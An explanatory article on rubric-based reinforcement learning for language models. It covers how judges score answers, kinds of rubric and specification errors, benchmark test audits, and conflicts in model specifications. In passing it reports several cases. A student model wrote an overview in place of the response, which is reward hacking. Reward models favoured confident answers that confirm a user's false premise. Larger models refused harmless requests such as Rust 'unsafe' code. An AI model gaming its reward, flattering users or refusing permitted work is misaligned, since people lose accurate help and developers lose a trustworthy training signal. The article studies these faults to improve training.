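# Errors in the rubrics of automated judges and their effect on the models trained with them

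## What is a judge's rubric, and what makes one wrong?

Rubric-based training is a method for improving a language model on tasks where no program can check the answer. The model being trained, the student (called the policy in technical papers), answers a question. A second language model, the judge (also called the verifier or grader), scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. The score becomes the student's reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A mistake in the rubric can therefore cause the student to be rewarded for a wrong answer, even when the judge applies the rubric correctly.

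In mathematics and programming, developers can compute a reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. Medical advice and scientific explanation allow no such check. The older solution is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons of answers to rate quality with a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large volumes of comparisons. A rubric states the standard in ordinary language. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They define a rubric as a set of explicit, organised criteria, divided into independent units that a marker can check one at a time.

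### From question to reward

The procedure of Gunjal and colleagues shows the steps. They collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and as many in science, and a strong language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, working from a reference answer. A rubric had 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion carried a label (essential, important, optional or pitfall), which the researchers turned into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training the student, a small model from the Qwen family, wrote 16 answers to the same question. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided for each answer which criteria it met. The score of an answer is then

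score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. In words: add up the weights of the criteria met, and divide by the sum of all the weights. The division keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that a question with twenty criteria and a question with seven yield comparable rewards. An algorithm adjusts the student in the light of the scores, and the next round begins with fresh answers from the adjusted student. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. It did somewhat better in their tests, but adding up points remains a common approach.

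The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematics, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on web-searching models, describes how it uses the average score of the answers to one question as a baseline. Training makes answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. The size of the change depends on how far an answer's score is from the average, relative to the spread of scores in the group. Older methods trained an extra network to estimate how good an answer ought to be, but GRPO compares the answers with each other instead. Only differences within a group therefore affect training. If all 16 answers score 0.9, or all score 0.2, the student learns nothing from the rubric on that question.

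Many rubrics also list faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrase these positively, as things the answer avoids, so the formula above needs no change. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead allows negative weights. The judge marks a fault "met" if it is present and "not met" if it is absent. The answer earns the points for every fault it avoids, and the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. In HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a fault subtracts its points, and the divisor includes only the positive points. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives this last formula as its standard for open-ended tasks.

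On a rubric with 10 positive points and one fault worth −2, an answer that earns all ten points and commits the fault scores 10/12, or 0.83, by the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues and 8/10, or 0.80, by HealthBench's. An empty answer scores 0.17 by the first rule and 0 by the second. The gap can be wide over a whole benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one model, before any rubric training, at 0.212 by HealthBench's rule and 0.474 by their own. The choice of rule matters much less for training, because on any single question one score is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, and GRPO removes both the shift and the scale. The student learns the same thing under either rule unless the developer cuts off scores below zero.

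### Why is summer warm?

A small invented example makes the effect of a wrong criterion visible. The question is why summer is warm. The true reason is the tilt of the Earth's axis: the hemisphere that leans towards the Sun receives steeper sunlight and has longer days. Distance cannot be the reason, since the Earth comes closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. The author of the rubric wants to reward a correct explanation, but shares a common misconception and writes three criteria:

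- 5 points if the answer says that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer
- 3 points if it mentions the tilt of the axis
- 2 points if it is clear

The weights add up to 10. A judge that applies the text exactly as it stands will produce these scores:

| Answer | Distance (5) | Tilt (3) | Clarity (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear; explains summer by the tilt | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
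| Clear; mentions the tilt but names distance as the cause | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Clear; names distance and leaves out the tilt | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Muddled; names distance and leaves out the tilt | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The correct answer gets half marks. An answer that mentions the tilt but gives the wrong cause gets full marks, and even the answer that omits the tilt scores higher than the correct one if it is clear. If a group consists only of answers like those in the top two rows, the wrong ones always score above the group's average, so GRPO makes them more probable.

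The muddled answer gets the same score as the correct one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise adding points because quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. The score that reaches the student doesn't show which criteria produced it.

### Specification error and judge error

A developer describes the behaviour they want in a written rubric, the judge applies the rubric to reach verdicts, and those verdicts shape the student's behaviour. Errors can occur at more than one of these steps.

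A specification error is a difference between the written rubric and the intended criterion, meaning what the rubric's author wanted to reward. The error remains even if the judge applies the text perfectly. The 5 points for distance are one example. Others arise when a rubric leaves something out or contradicts itself.

A judge error occurs when the judge misapplies the rubric as written. Suppose a student explains summer by the high Sun and the long days but never mentions the tilt of Earth's axis. A judge that knows some astronomy may treat the tilt as implied and award the 3 points, although the criterion requires the answer to mention it. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the mistakes of the judges in their experiments, they repeatedly found that the judge had credited a claim the answer never made, because the context made it plausible.

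Both kinds of error can cause a false acceptance, in which the judge rewards an answer that the intended criterion would reject, or a false rejection, in which an answer that deserves the reward does not receive it. The distance criterion causes both, since it gives 5 points to the wrong answer and withholds them from the right one. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a judge withholds the 5 points because the claim is false, it has made a judge error, since the criterion requires only that the answer make the claim. But the resulting score is closer to what the author wanted.

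The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more careful judge would deny the 3 points for an unmentioned tilt, but the more faithfully a judge follows the text, the more reliably it rewards the error about distance. Mahmoud and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations". To find judge errors, they gave the same answers and rubrics to three stronger models from different companies, and looked for criteria that the training judge had credited and all three rejected. To find faults in the rubrics, they compared the preferences of strong judges that saw the rubric with rubric-free judgement, in which the same models compare answers without it. If the preference reverses without the rubric, the rubric is suspect. Their second category mostly concerns what a rubric fails to penalise, whereas specification error also covers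 a criterion that is plainly false.

Neither test measures the intention directly. The three models are a stand-in for better judgement, and Mahmoud and colleagues decline to treat them as ground truth. The intention is usually not written down, or the rubric would already contain it. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) observe that criteria typically specify what to evaluate but not how, and that a student can exploit the gap between the literal wording and the meaning. They class this as their own synthesis of the literature, a grade below an established finding. When a language model writes the rubric, as in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, no person had an intention for each criterion, so the text has to be measured against the intention of the people who commissioned it.

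### A short history

Developers trained language models with written criteria well before they used weighted rubrics. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of principles instead of human labels for harmful answers. They did this partly so that developers could change the objective by editing the list, without collecting new labels. The principles were the same for every question. Over the next two years, according to Chen and colleagues, developers used explicit criteria mainly to evaluate models at first, then increasingly to guide their training.

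Two papers from July 2025, including *Rubrics as Rewards*, moved to criteria written for each question. The best variant in *Rubrics as Rewards* achieved a relative improvement of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over a judge that simply rates answers from 1 to 10. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes checklists that a language model wrote for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The checklists consist of yes/no questions, each with an importance between 0 and 100. The judge scored two answers on every question, and the answer with the higher weighted average counted as the better one. The student then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the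 preferred answer relative to the other and does not use GRPO's groups. The student improved on all five benchmarks in the study, which none of the rival methods did.

These experiments also produced an early case of what looks like specification error. In the first trials, the student sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward is for. They treated it as a gap in the checklists and added a maximum-weight item to every list for whether the answer addressed the request directly and suited its context. As precedent, they cite researchers who reported a similar problem in 2023 and had added three hand-picked instructions to their reward model in all cases.

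### Rubric rewards in 2026

By 2026, developers were using the method to train commercial models. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's developers define criteria for conversation and role-play that include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. DeepSeek goes further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replacing conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons in words. The same network learns both to answer and to judge, which DeepSeek says makes the scoring very robust. The judge probably also shares the misconceptions of the model it is judging, though DeepSeek does not test for this in the report. It is hard to tell from outside how large a part rubrics play in training such models because, as Shan and Shao point out, developers often document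 these practices only in part.

Medicine is still a common subject in published experiments. *Rubricon* (2026) describes training a recent Qwen model on 1,204 HealthBench questions with machine-written rubrics, then testing it on 500 other questions with expert-written rubrics. This design gives some protection against specification error, because the final test doesn't use the rubrics the model was trained on.

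In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the students are research agents that search for sources and write long reports. The rubric supplies the largest part of the reward, and format, citations and use of search supply smaller parts. *Autorubric* (2026) applies the method to complicated instructions, with about seven expert-checked criteria for each of 402 prompts. The average rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a modest gain, and the same prompts were also used to choose the best version of the student. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) covers everyday chatbot requests, with one model proposing the criteria and another judging the answers.

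Shan and Shao's survey extends the list to images and speech. One speech system they describe, Step-Audio-R1.5, uses rubrics for the content of a spoken dialogue and the consistency of the speaker's persona, but uses ordinary comparisons between answers for tone and naturalness.

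## What kinds of mistake do rubrics contain, and how common are they?

The distance criterion in the summer example is false, but a rubric can also reward the wrong answer when all its criteria are true, for instance because a criterion is vague, missing or worth too many points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such faults into nine failure modes, called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy).

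They derived the list from criticisms of 85 existing rubrics. Human experts had written some of the rubrics, and language models had written the rest, including checklists from Viswanathan and colleagues. In the first round, three experts wrote down whatever they found wrong, without predefined categories. A language model grouped their complaints into candidate categories, which the experts revised and tested on the next batch of rubrics. They stopped after four rounds, when further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

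### The nine modes

The examples in the table follow those of Aich and colleagues.

| Failure mode | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words with nothing to anchor them | For a summary of a study: 10 points if it is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact but has no answer, source or procedure to check it against | For 30 invoices: 10 points if the totals are correct, with no list of the totals |
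| Non-atomic criteria | One item bundles several requirements and has no rule for partial credit | 10 points if a summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | For a 200-word email with a subject line: points for tone and grammar only |
| Misalignment | The criterion serves the wrong objective or rests on an incorrect assumption | For a haiku about winter: 5 points for at least five academic citations |
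| Rigidity | The criterion is stricter or narrower than the prompt | For code that reads a data file: points only if it uses one particular library |
| Redundancy | Two or more criteria score the same behaviour | 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackability | An answer can reach full marks by inflating surface features | For a recommendation: points for ten pros and ten cons, with no check on relevance |
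| Miscalibrated weighting | The points do not match the importance of the requirements | For a memo on a decision: 5 points for the filename, 1 for the recommendation |

Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria threaten what Aich and colleagues call reliability, because two judges can reach different verdicts on the same answer. The other six modes threaten content validity, the match between what a rubric scores and what its author wanted to score. Those six are clearly specification errors. The reliability modes are harder to distinguish from judge error, because a judge can hardly misapply a phrase such as "sufficiently detailed" when the phrase doesn't settle which answers pass.

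Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, report a small case of this from Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written training data. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The verdict was defensible, since both words begin with the same letter. The criterion was then revised to specify poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. After that, the judge's verdicts matched those of the criterion's author, both on the original poem and on a version altered to deserve the opposite verdict.

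The content-validity failure modes affect scores in different ways. Rigidity causes false rejections, because good code loses points for using a different library from the one the rubric names. Missing criteria and hackability mainly cause false acceptances. Misalignment causes both, as when a haiku gains points for including a reference list and a proper haiku loses points for lacking one.

Redundant items and miscalibrated weights distort the total score without making any individual verdict wrong. The three clarity items in the table make clarity worth 15 points, regardless of how much the rubric's author meant it to count. In the full version of the memo example, the rubric gives 5 points for the filename, 5 for reporting a certain error figure, 5 for clear headings and 1 for the recommendation itself. A memo that does everything except make a recommendation scores 15/16, or 0.94. Aich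 and colleagues compare this with a sound rubric that gives 5 points for the right recommendation, 3 for the figure and 1 for the filename. Under that rubric, the same memo scores 4/9, or 0.44.

Splitting bundled criteria, the usual remedy, can go too far. Mehta and colleagues warn that insisting on literally one requirement per criterion weakens the reward, and they aim instead for the smallest unit that is still meaningful. In the summer rubric, for example, any answer that mentions the tilt of the axis earns the 3 points for tilt, even one that says the tilt brings the hemisphere closer to the Sun. That answer would not earn the points if a single criterion required it to explain that the tilt causes the steeper sunlight.

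Contradictory criteria have no mode of their own among the nine, although one of RIFT's decision rules still refers to a "Self-Contradictory" label.

### Defects that appear when answers differ

An editor can look for most of the RIFT modes by reading the prompt and the rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead defines defects by what happens when a judge applies the rubric to several attempts at the task. RubricCraft is a Microsoft system for building and repairing rubrics, and its developers tried it on spreadsheet work.

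Their invented example is a request to add a Total column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric's three criteria cover the new column's label, the correctness of the sums and whether the other sheets are unchanged. Three attempts show that the rubric is incomplete. The first puts a live formula in each row. The second calculates the same totals but pastes them in as fixed numbers. The third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet.

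The rubric is *incomplete* because it gives the same score to the attempts with live formulas and with pasted numbers, although only the formulas will update when someone changes a monthly figure. The criterion applied to the restyled heading is *non-checkable* because the verdict depends on whether the judge thinks restyling modifies a sheet. The criteria for the label and the sums are *non-discriminative* because all three attempts meet them, so they don't separate any of the attempts. The example doesn't contain the remaining defect, an *unfair* criterion, which demands something the task does not require or the input makes impossible.

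RubricCraft's classes only partly match RIFT's. Unfairness covers rigidity and much of misalignment, and non-checkability covers subjective language and ungrounded verification. Incompleteness is broader than RIFT's missing criteria, which covers only requirements that the prompt implies. It also includes requirements like the live formulas in the example, which the user never asked for but most users would want. None of RubricCraft's classes concerns weights.

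Non-discrimination has no equivalent among the nine modes, and it may not be a mistake. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat it only as a reason to recheck the criterion, because every competent attempt may rightly satisfy a safety requirement. Such a requirement has no effect in GRPO until the student begins to violate it.

### The plain factual error

Neither list has a separate category for criteria that are factually wrong. The distance criterion passes most of RIFT's tests because it is a single, plainly worded requirement, it is relevant to the question, and any judge can tell whether an answer meets it.

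The nearest mode is misalignment, whose definition includes incorrect assumptions. RIFT's decision rules describe these as assumptions about the setting, such as the wrong jurisdiction or audience. But when Aich and colleagues planted faults in sound rubrics for an experiment, their instructions for misalignment also allowed a factually incorrect assumption about the task. The distance criterion therefore fits loosely under misalignment, but not under ungrounded verification, which covers a missing answer key rather than a wrong one. The criterion is unfair by RubricCraft's definition, because correct answers fail it, but that definition doesn't cover the wrong answers that pass.

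A check for misalignment can miss a factual error. The checker asks whether a criterion belongs to the task, and distance from the Sun does seem to belong to a question about the seasons. Only someone who knows astronomy would spot the error. The standard remedy for ungrounded criteria can even make a factual error worse. Mehta and colleagues advise rubric writers to put the answer in the criterion, so that the judge can check it without relying on memory. This is sensible when the answer is right, but a wrong answer instructs the judge to mark down correct responses that it might otherwise have graded correctly.

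### Where the errors come from

Some errors occur because the rubric writer reads the prompt too literally. Mehta and colleagues imagine a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric writer who takes this request literally will reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Each criterion may be clear and easy to check, but a model trained on the rubric will learn to attend to the wording of a request and ignore its context. Rubric writers at Surge AI therefore read several answers first and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues add that rubrics written by language models tend to miss such unstated intentions. They present this as a reason to employ experts, which is also their company's business, rather than as a finding from their experiments.

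Rubrics can also contain mistakes copied from a wrong reference answer when a model writes the rubric from it. Hasanbeig and colleagues found this in a spreadsheet benchmark that supplies a finished workbook for each task. They revised rubrics using attempts by three different models, then audited 19 tasks where this led to a change that a single model's attempt had not prompted. The finished workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19. Models and rubric had already disagreed on these tasks, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often reference answers are wrong in general. Another limitation is that the auditors were AI agents. Even so, if several independent models disagree with a rubric in the same way, its author has good reason to recheck the reference.

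When a language model writes a rubric from the task alone, it also leaves things out. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rubrics after seeing only the request and the starting workbook. Its criteria covered 57 per cent of the benchmark's required corrections and contradicted 14.0 per cent of the benchmark's reference values. The full RubricCraft procedure, which also shows the model how the finished workbook differs from the starting one, reduced the contradictions to 2.6 per cent. It covered only 46 per cent of the corrections, though its rubrics were much shorter. Access to the answers thus did far more to prevent false criteria than to prevent omissions. The rubric may have been right in some of the contradictions, because the finished workbooks contain errors.

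A rubric can also accurately describe preferences that should not be rewarded. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method for finding out what a reward model has learned. A language model proposes rubrics, and a judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. The language model receives more reward when the judge's preferences agree more closely with the reward model's. After many rounds, the language model produces a readable rubric that imitates the reward model, including its faults.

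Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The ordinary users' rubric ranked concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that confidently accept the user's premise and confirm the user's hint. If a user asks whether summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, a judge with such a rubric would tend to favour the answer that agrees. The experts' rubric emphasised accuracy more and penalised invented details. In a separate trial with web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

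The misplaced priorities in these rubrics started with the human comparisons. People who choose between two answers may reward confidence and polish without noticing an error, and a rubric fitted to their choices turns that habit into a written standard. Sodhi and colleagues built the rubrics to inspect reward models and left training students on edited versions to future work, so how much harm this does in training is still a prediction. The rubrics also describe the reward models incompletely. On new pairs, those for the ordinary users agreed with the reward model about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

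### How often rubrics are wrong

There is no general count of errors in rubrics. Aich and colleagues labelled faults in real rubrics to build their taxonomy, but do not report how often each type occurred. The available figures each cover one type of fault or one collection of rubrics.

The clearest figure is for errors in weights. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the weights and the votes, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In 12 rubrics every criterion had the same number of votes, so there was no order to compare. Of the remaining 48, 10 had a negative correlation,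 meaning that they tended to give more weight to criteria the panel judged less essential.

However, GPT-5.5 simulated the panel. It read the instructions for each task, invented five expert profiles to suit it, and supplied the votes. For a review of ambulance records in heart cases, the profiles included a medical director and a cardiologist. The finding is therefore only that a model disagreed with the human authors about what mattered, and in some cases the authors may have been right. Any correlation below zero, however slight, also counts as backwards, and five votes make a coarse scale.

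The average correlation across the 48 rubrics was weakly positive (0.195). Across all 60 rubrics, criteria that most of the panel called essential carried about 84 per cent of the weight on average. Most experts therefore seem to give the bulk of the points to roughly the right criteria, but to be much less reliable at ordering criteria by importance within a rubric. A panel of human experts would need to check whether a fifth of expert rubrics really have their priorities reversed.

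Hasanbeig and colleagues provide a rough figure for machine-written rubrics. RubricCraft completed rubrics for 302 spreadsheet tasks and sent 58 of the first drafts, or 19 per cent, back for repair. The system allowed any fault that moved the grade by less than a fifth of the scale, so the figure leaves out smaller errors. It may also include some unnecessary repairs, because language models decided which drafts needed them.

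### Errors in automatic tests

There are larger audits of the tests used to decide whether a program works. These tests are a useful comparison with rubrics because no language model applies them. A computer runs each test exactly as written, so a wrong verdict almost always comes from a specification error, meaning a fault in the test or the task description.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

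In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, which corresponds to RIFT's rigidity. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description, a form of misalignment. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two. Another 5.1 per cent of the problems had other flaws.

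The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are bound to be common among problems that models fail. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. Choosing problems this way is also more likely to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code, because the latter tend to be among the problems that models appear to solve.

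OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026 it audited that one too, and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken overall.

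The faults in SWE-Bench Pro included overly strict tests, descriptions that left out something the tests required, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. This time the auditors also looked for tests that checked too little and let incomplete repairs through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1 per cent, so the agents evidently found it harder to detect.

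Models must be passing some tasks with broken tests, because the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent and OpenAI considers only about 70 per cent of the tasks sound. Lax tests explain part of this. A model may also have already learned the hidden requirement. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests needed but the description did not explicitly require. The parameter appears in the software's public release notes.

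These rates can't be carried over to rubrics, because the tests came from software projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular change and not to judge every possible solution. People who write rubrics at least know that they are writing a marking scheme. However, careful review failed to remove the errors from SWE-bench Verified, even with three expert readings per problem, and that finding does carry over.

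The two benchmarks are used mainly to measure models, but Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found a defect that had already affected training. They were using GRPO to train models on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams. A program stripped out differences in format and then compared each final answer with the correct one. It failed to remove a typeset degree mark, so it marked 62° wrong when the correct answer was 62.

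Cakiroglu and colleagues repaired the program and used it to rescore 57,600 stored answers. The verdict changed on 237 of them (0.4 per cent), in every case from incorrect to correct. This figure is not comparable with the 30 per cent for SWE-Bench Pro, which counts faulty tasks rather than verdicts. The errors were few but systematic, because they depended on a feature of the answer that a student can learn to avoid. Most of the stored answers came from models trained with the faulty program, and some of those models may already have learned to leave out the degree mark. If so, the count understates how often the error occurred during training. The researchers corrected all their published evaluations, but five of their training runs on Geometry3K had used rewards from the faulty program.

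## What happens when a specification contradicts itself?

The faulty program in the geometry experiment enforced a single standard, which was to leave out the degree mark. A specification that contradicts itself contains more than one standard, and which one the student learns may depend on something other than what the author intended.

A specification contradicts itself when two of its criteria exclude each other, as when one asks for a single sentence and another for at least three. Two principles may also be compatible on most questions but conflict on a few. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An answer that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes may be accurate, but it is unlikely to reduce the user's anxiety. Many other medical questions would not cause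 this conflict.

Finally, a single criterion may have two readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms that political traditions understand differently, such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". The paper distinguishes such ambiguity from vagueness, where a term's meaning is clear but its boundary is not.

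### A conflict settled by arithmetic

Suppose that a new rubric for the question about summer has two criteria:

- 6 points if the answer explains the tilt of the axis, the height of the Sun and the length of the day, in a sentence each
- 4 points if the whole answer is one sentence

No answer can score more than 0.6. If the student could meet either criterion at will, training would favour the longer answer, because it carries more points. But suppose that the student forgets one of the three explanations in half of its longer answers. A group of 16 answers might then look like this:

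| Answers | Score | Difference from the average (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with one sentence | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| 4 with three sentences, complete | 0.6 | +0.25 |
| 4 with three sentences, one explanation missing | 0 | −0.35 |

GRPO makes the complete long answers more probable, but the failed ones have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The differences from the mean score add up to −0.4 for the eight long answers and +0.4 for the eight short ones, so the student moves towards single sentences. At a success rate of two in three, a long answer scores 0.4 on average, the same as a short one. If the student exceeds that rate while it still writes long answers, training favours the heavier criterion. If it stops writing long answers before then, every answer scores 0.4 and the student learns nothing more from this question.

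The author may have chosen 6 and 4 to show how much each quality matters on its own, without deciding which should take priority when they conflict. The outcome depends on those weights and on which criterion the student finds easier. A developer who watches only the average score may also mistake the 0.6 ceiling for a sign that the student has more to learn.

Adding points hides the problem because, as Chen and colleagues explain in their survey, a plain weighted sum assumes that each criterion contributes independently. Real rubrics contain dependencies, such as a criterion that should count only when another is met. Here the author could remove the contradiction by requiring one sentence if the user asks for a short answer and three otherwise.

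Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum of the verdicts with a statistical model that treats them as evidence of a single underlying quality. They restrict the model to rubrics whose criteria all point towards the same target. Two criteria that exclude each other fit that requirement poorly, so the rubric's author still has to resolve the conflict, even with a more sophisticated formula.

### Searching for conflicts with difficult questions

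Principles that conflict only on some questions are harder to find, because each looks reasonable on its own. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated questions to expose such conflicts in model specifications, the long documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. These are much broader than a rubric for one question, but developers also use them to produce training signals.

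The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write a request for each pair that brought the two into conflict. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. This sets obedience to the user's instructions against the interests of the business. Further versions of each request leaned towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied subset of 300,000.

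Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. To measure disagreement, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). They used this range as a rubric to score the actual answers. For each of the two values, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, and took the larger as the scenario's disagreement. For example, if five models score 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 on one value and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on the other, the standard deviations are about 1.8 and 0.5. The disagreement is therefore 1.8, which exceeds the study's threshold of 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

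To link disagreement to the specification's text, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. They gave three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole document and had them assess whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. They flagged an answer if most of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

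The paper reports that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where disagreement was high, but this ratio covers only scenarios in which all five models were flagged. That happened in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1 per cent of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. When the researchers grouped scenarios by degree of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent in the lowest group to 9.7 per cent in the highest. Even in the highest group, at least one model gave an acceptable answer in more than 90 per cent of scenarios.

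### Does disagreement point to a fault in the text?

OpenAI trained all five models to follow the same document, so they should give similar answers when it settles a question, but their answers may differ when it does not. Similar answers can all fail because the models share a weakness. That explanation is less likely when five very different answers all fail, and perhaps no answer can pass.

Zhang and colleagues found cases that fit this explanation. Some requests could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. Refusing them violated the principle of assuming the user's best intentions, while answering them violated a safety principle. The specification did not list the risks in question, so it gave no way to choose between the two principles.

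However, models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus. Larger models also refused to write code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of the language, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. The five OpenAI models also differ in size and training. Difficult questions may produce both more disagreement and more violations, even if the specification is clear.

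The format of a question can add to the disagreement. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, these made up 48 to 100 per cent of the answers. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a firm priority when it has none. This affects the stress test less than a strict either/or question, because the models could respond freely, including with a compromise or a refusal.

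Agreement between models can also hide a fault. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, these refusals conflicted with the specification, under which models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The specification also includes a similar example, a business plan for a tobacco company, in which the model should comply. But factual accuracy is also one of its principles, and all five models seem to have given it priority.

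The stress test is therefore better for choosing passages to reread than for counting contradictions. A stronger test would be to revise a disputed passage, retrain the models and see whether they then agreed, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this. They tested the 11 April 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI revises from time to time, so particular conflicts may have disappeared since.

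### When judges disagree about the text

The three judges in the stress test also often disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 found no false statements in the curriculum and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it for sacrificing accuracy by leaving out two well-established theories. The specification calls for factual accuracy but does not make clear whether an omission can violate that requirement.

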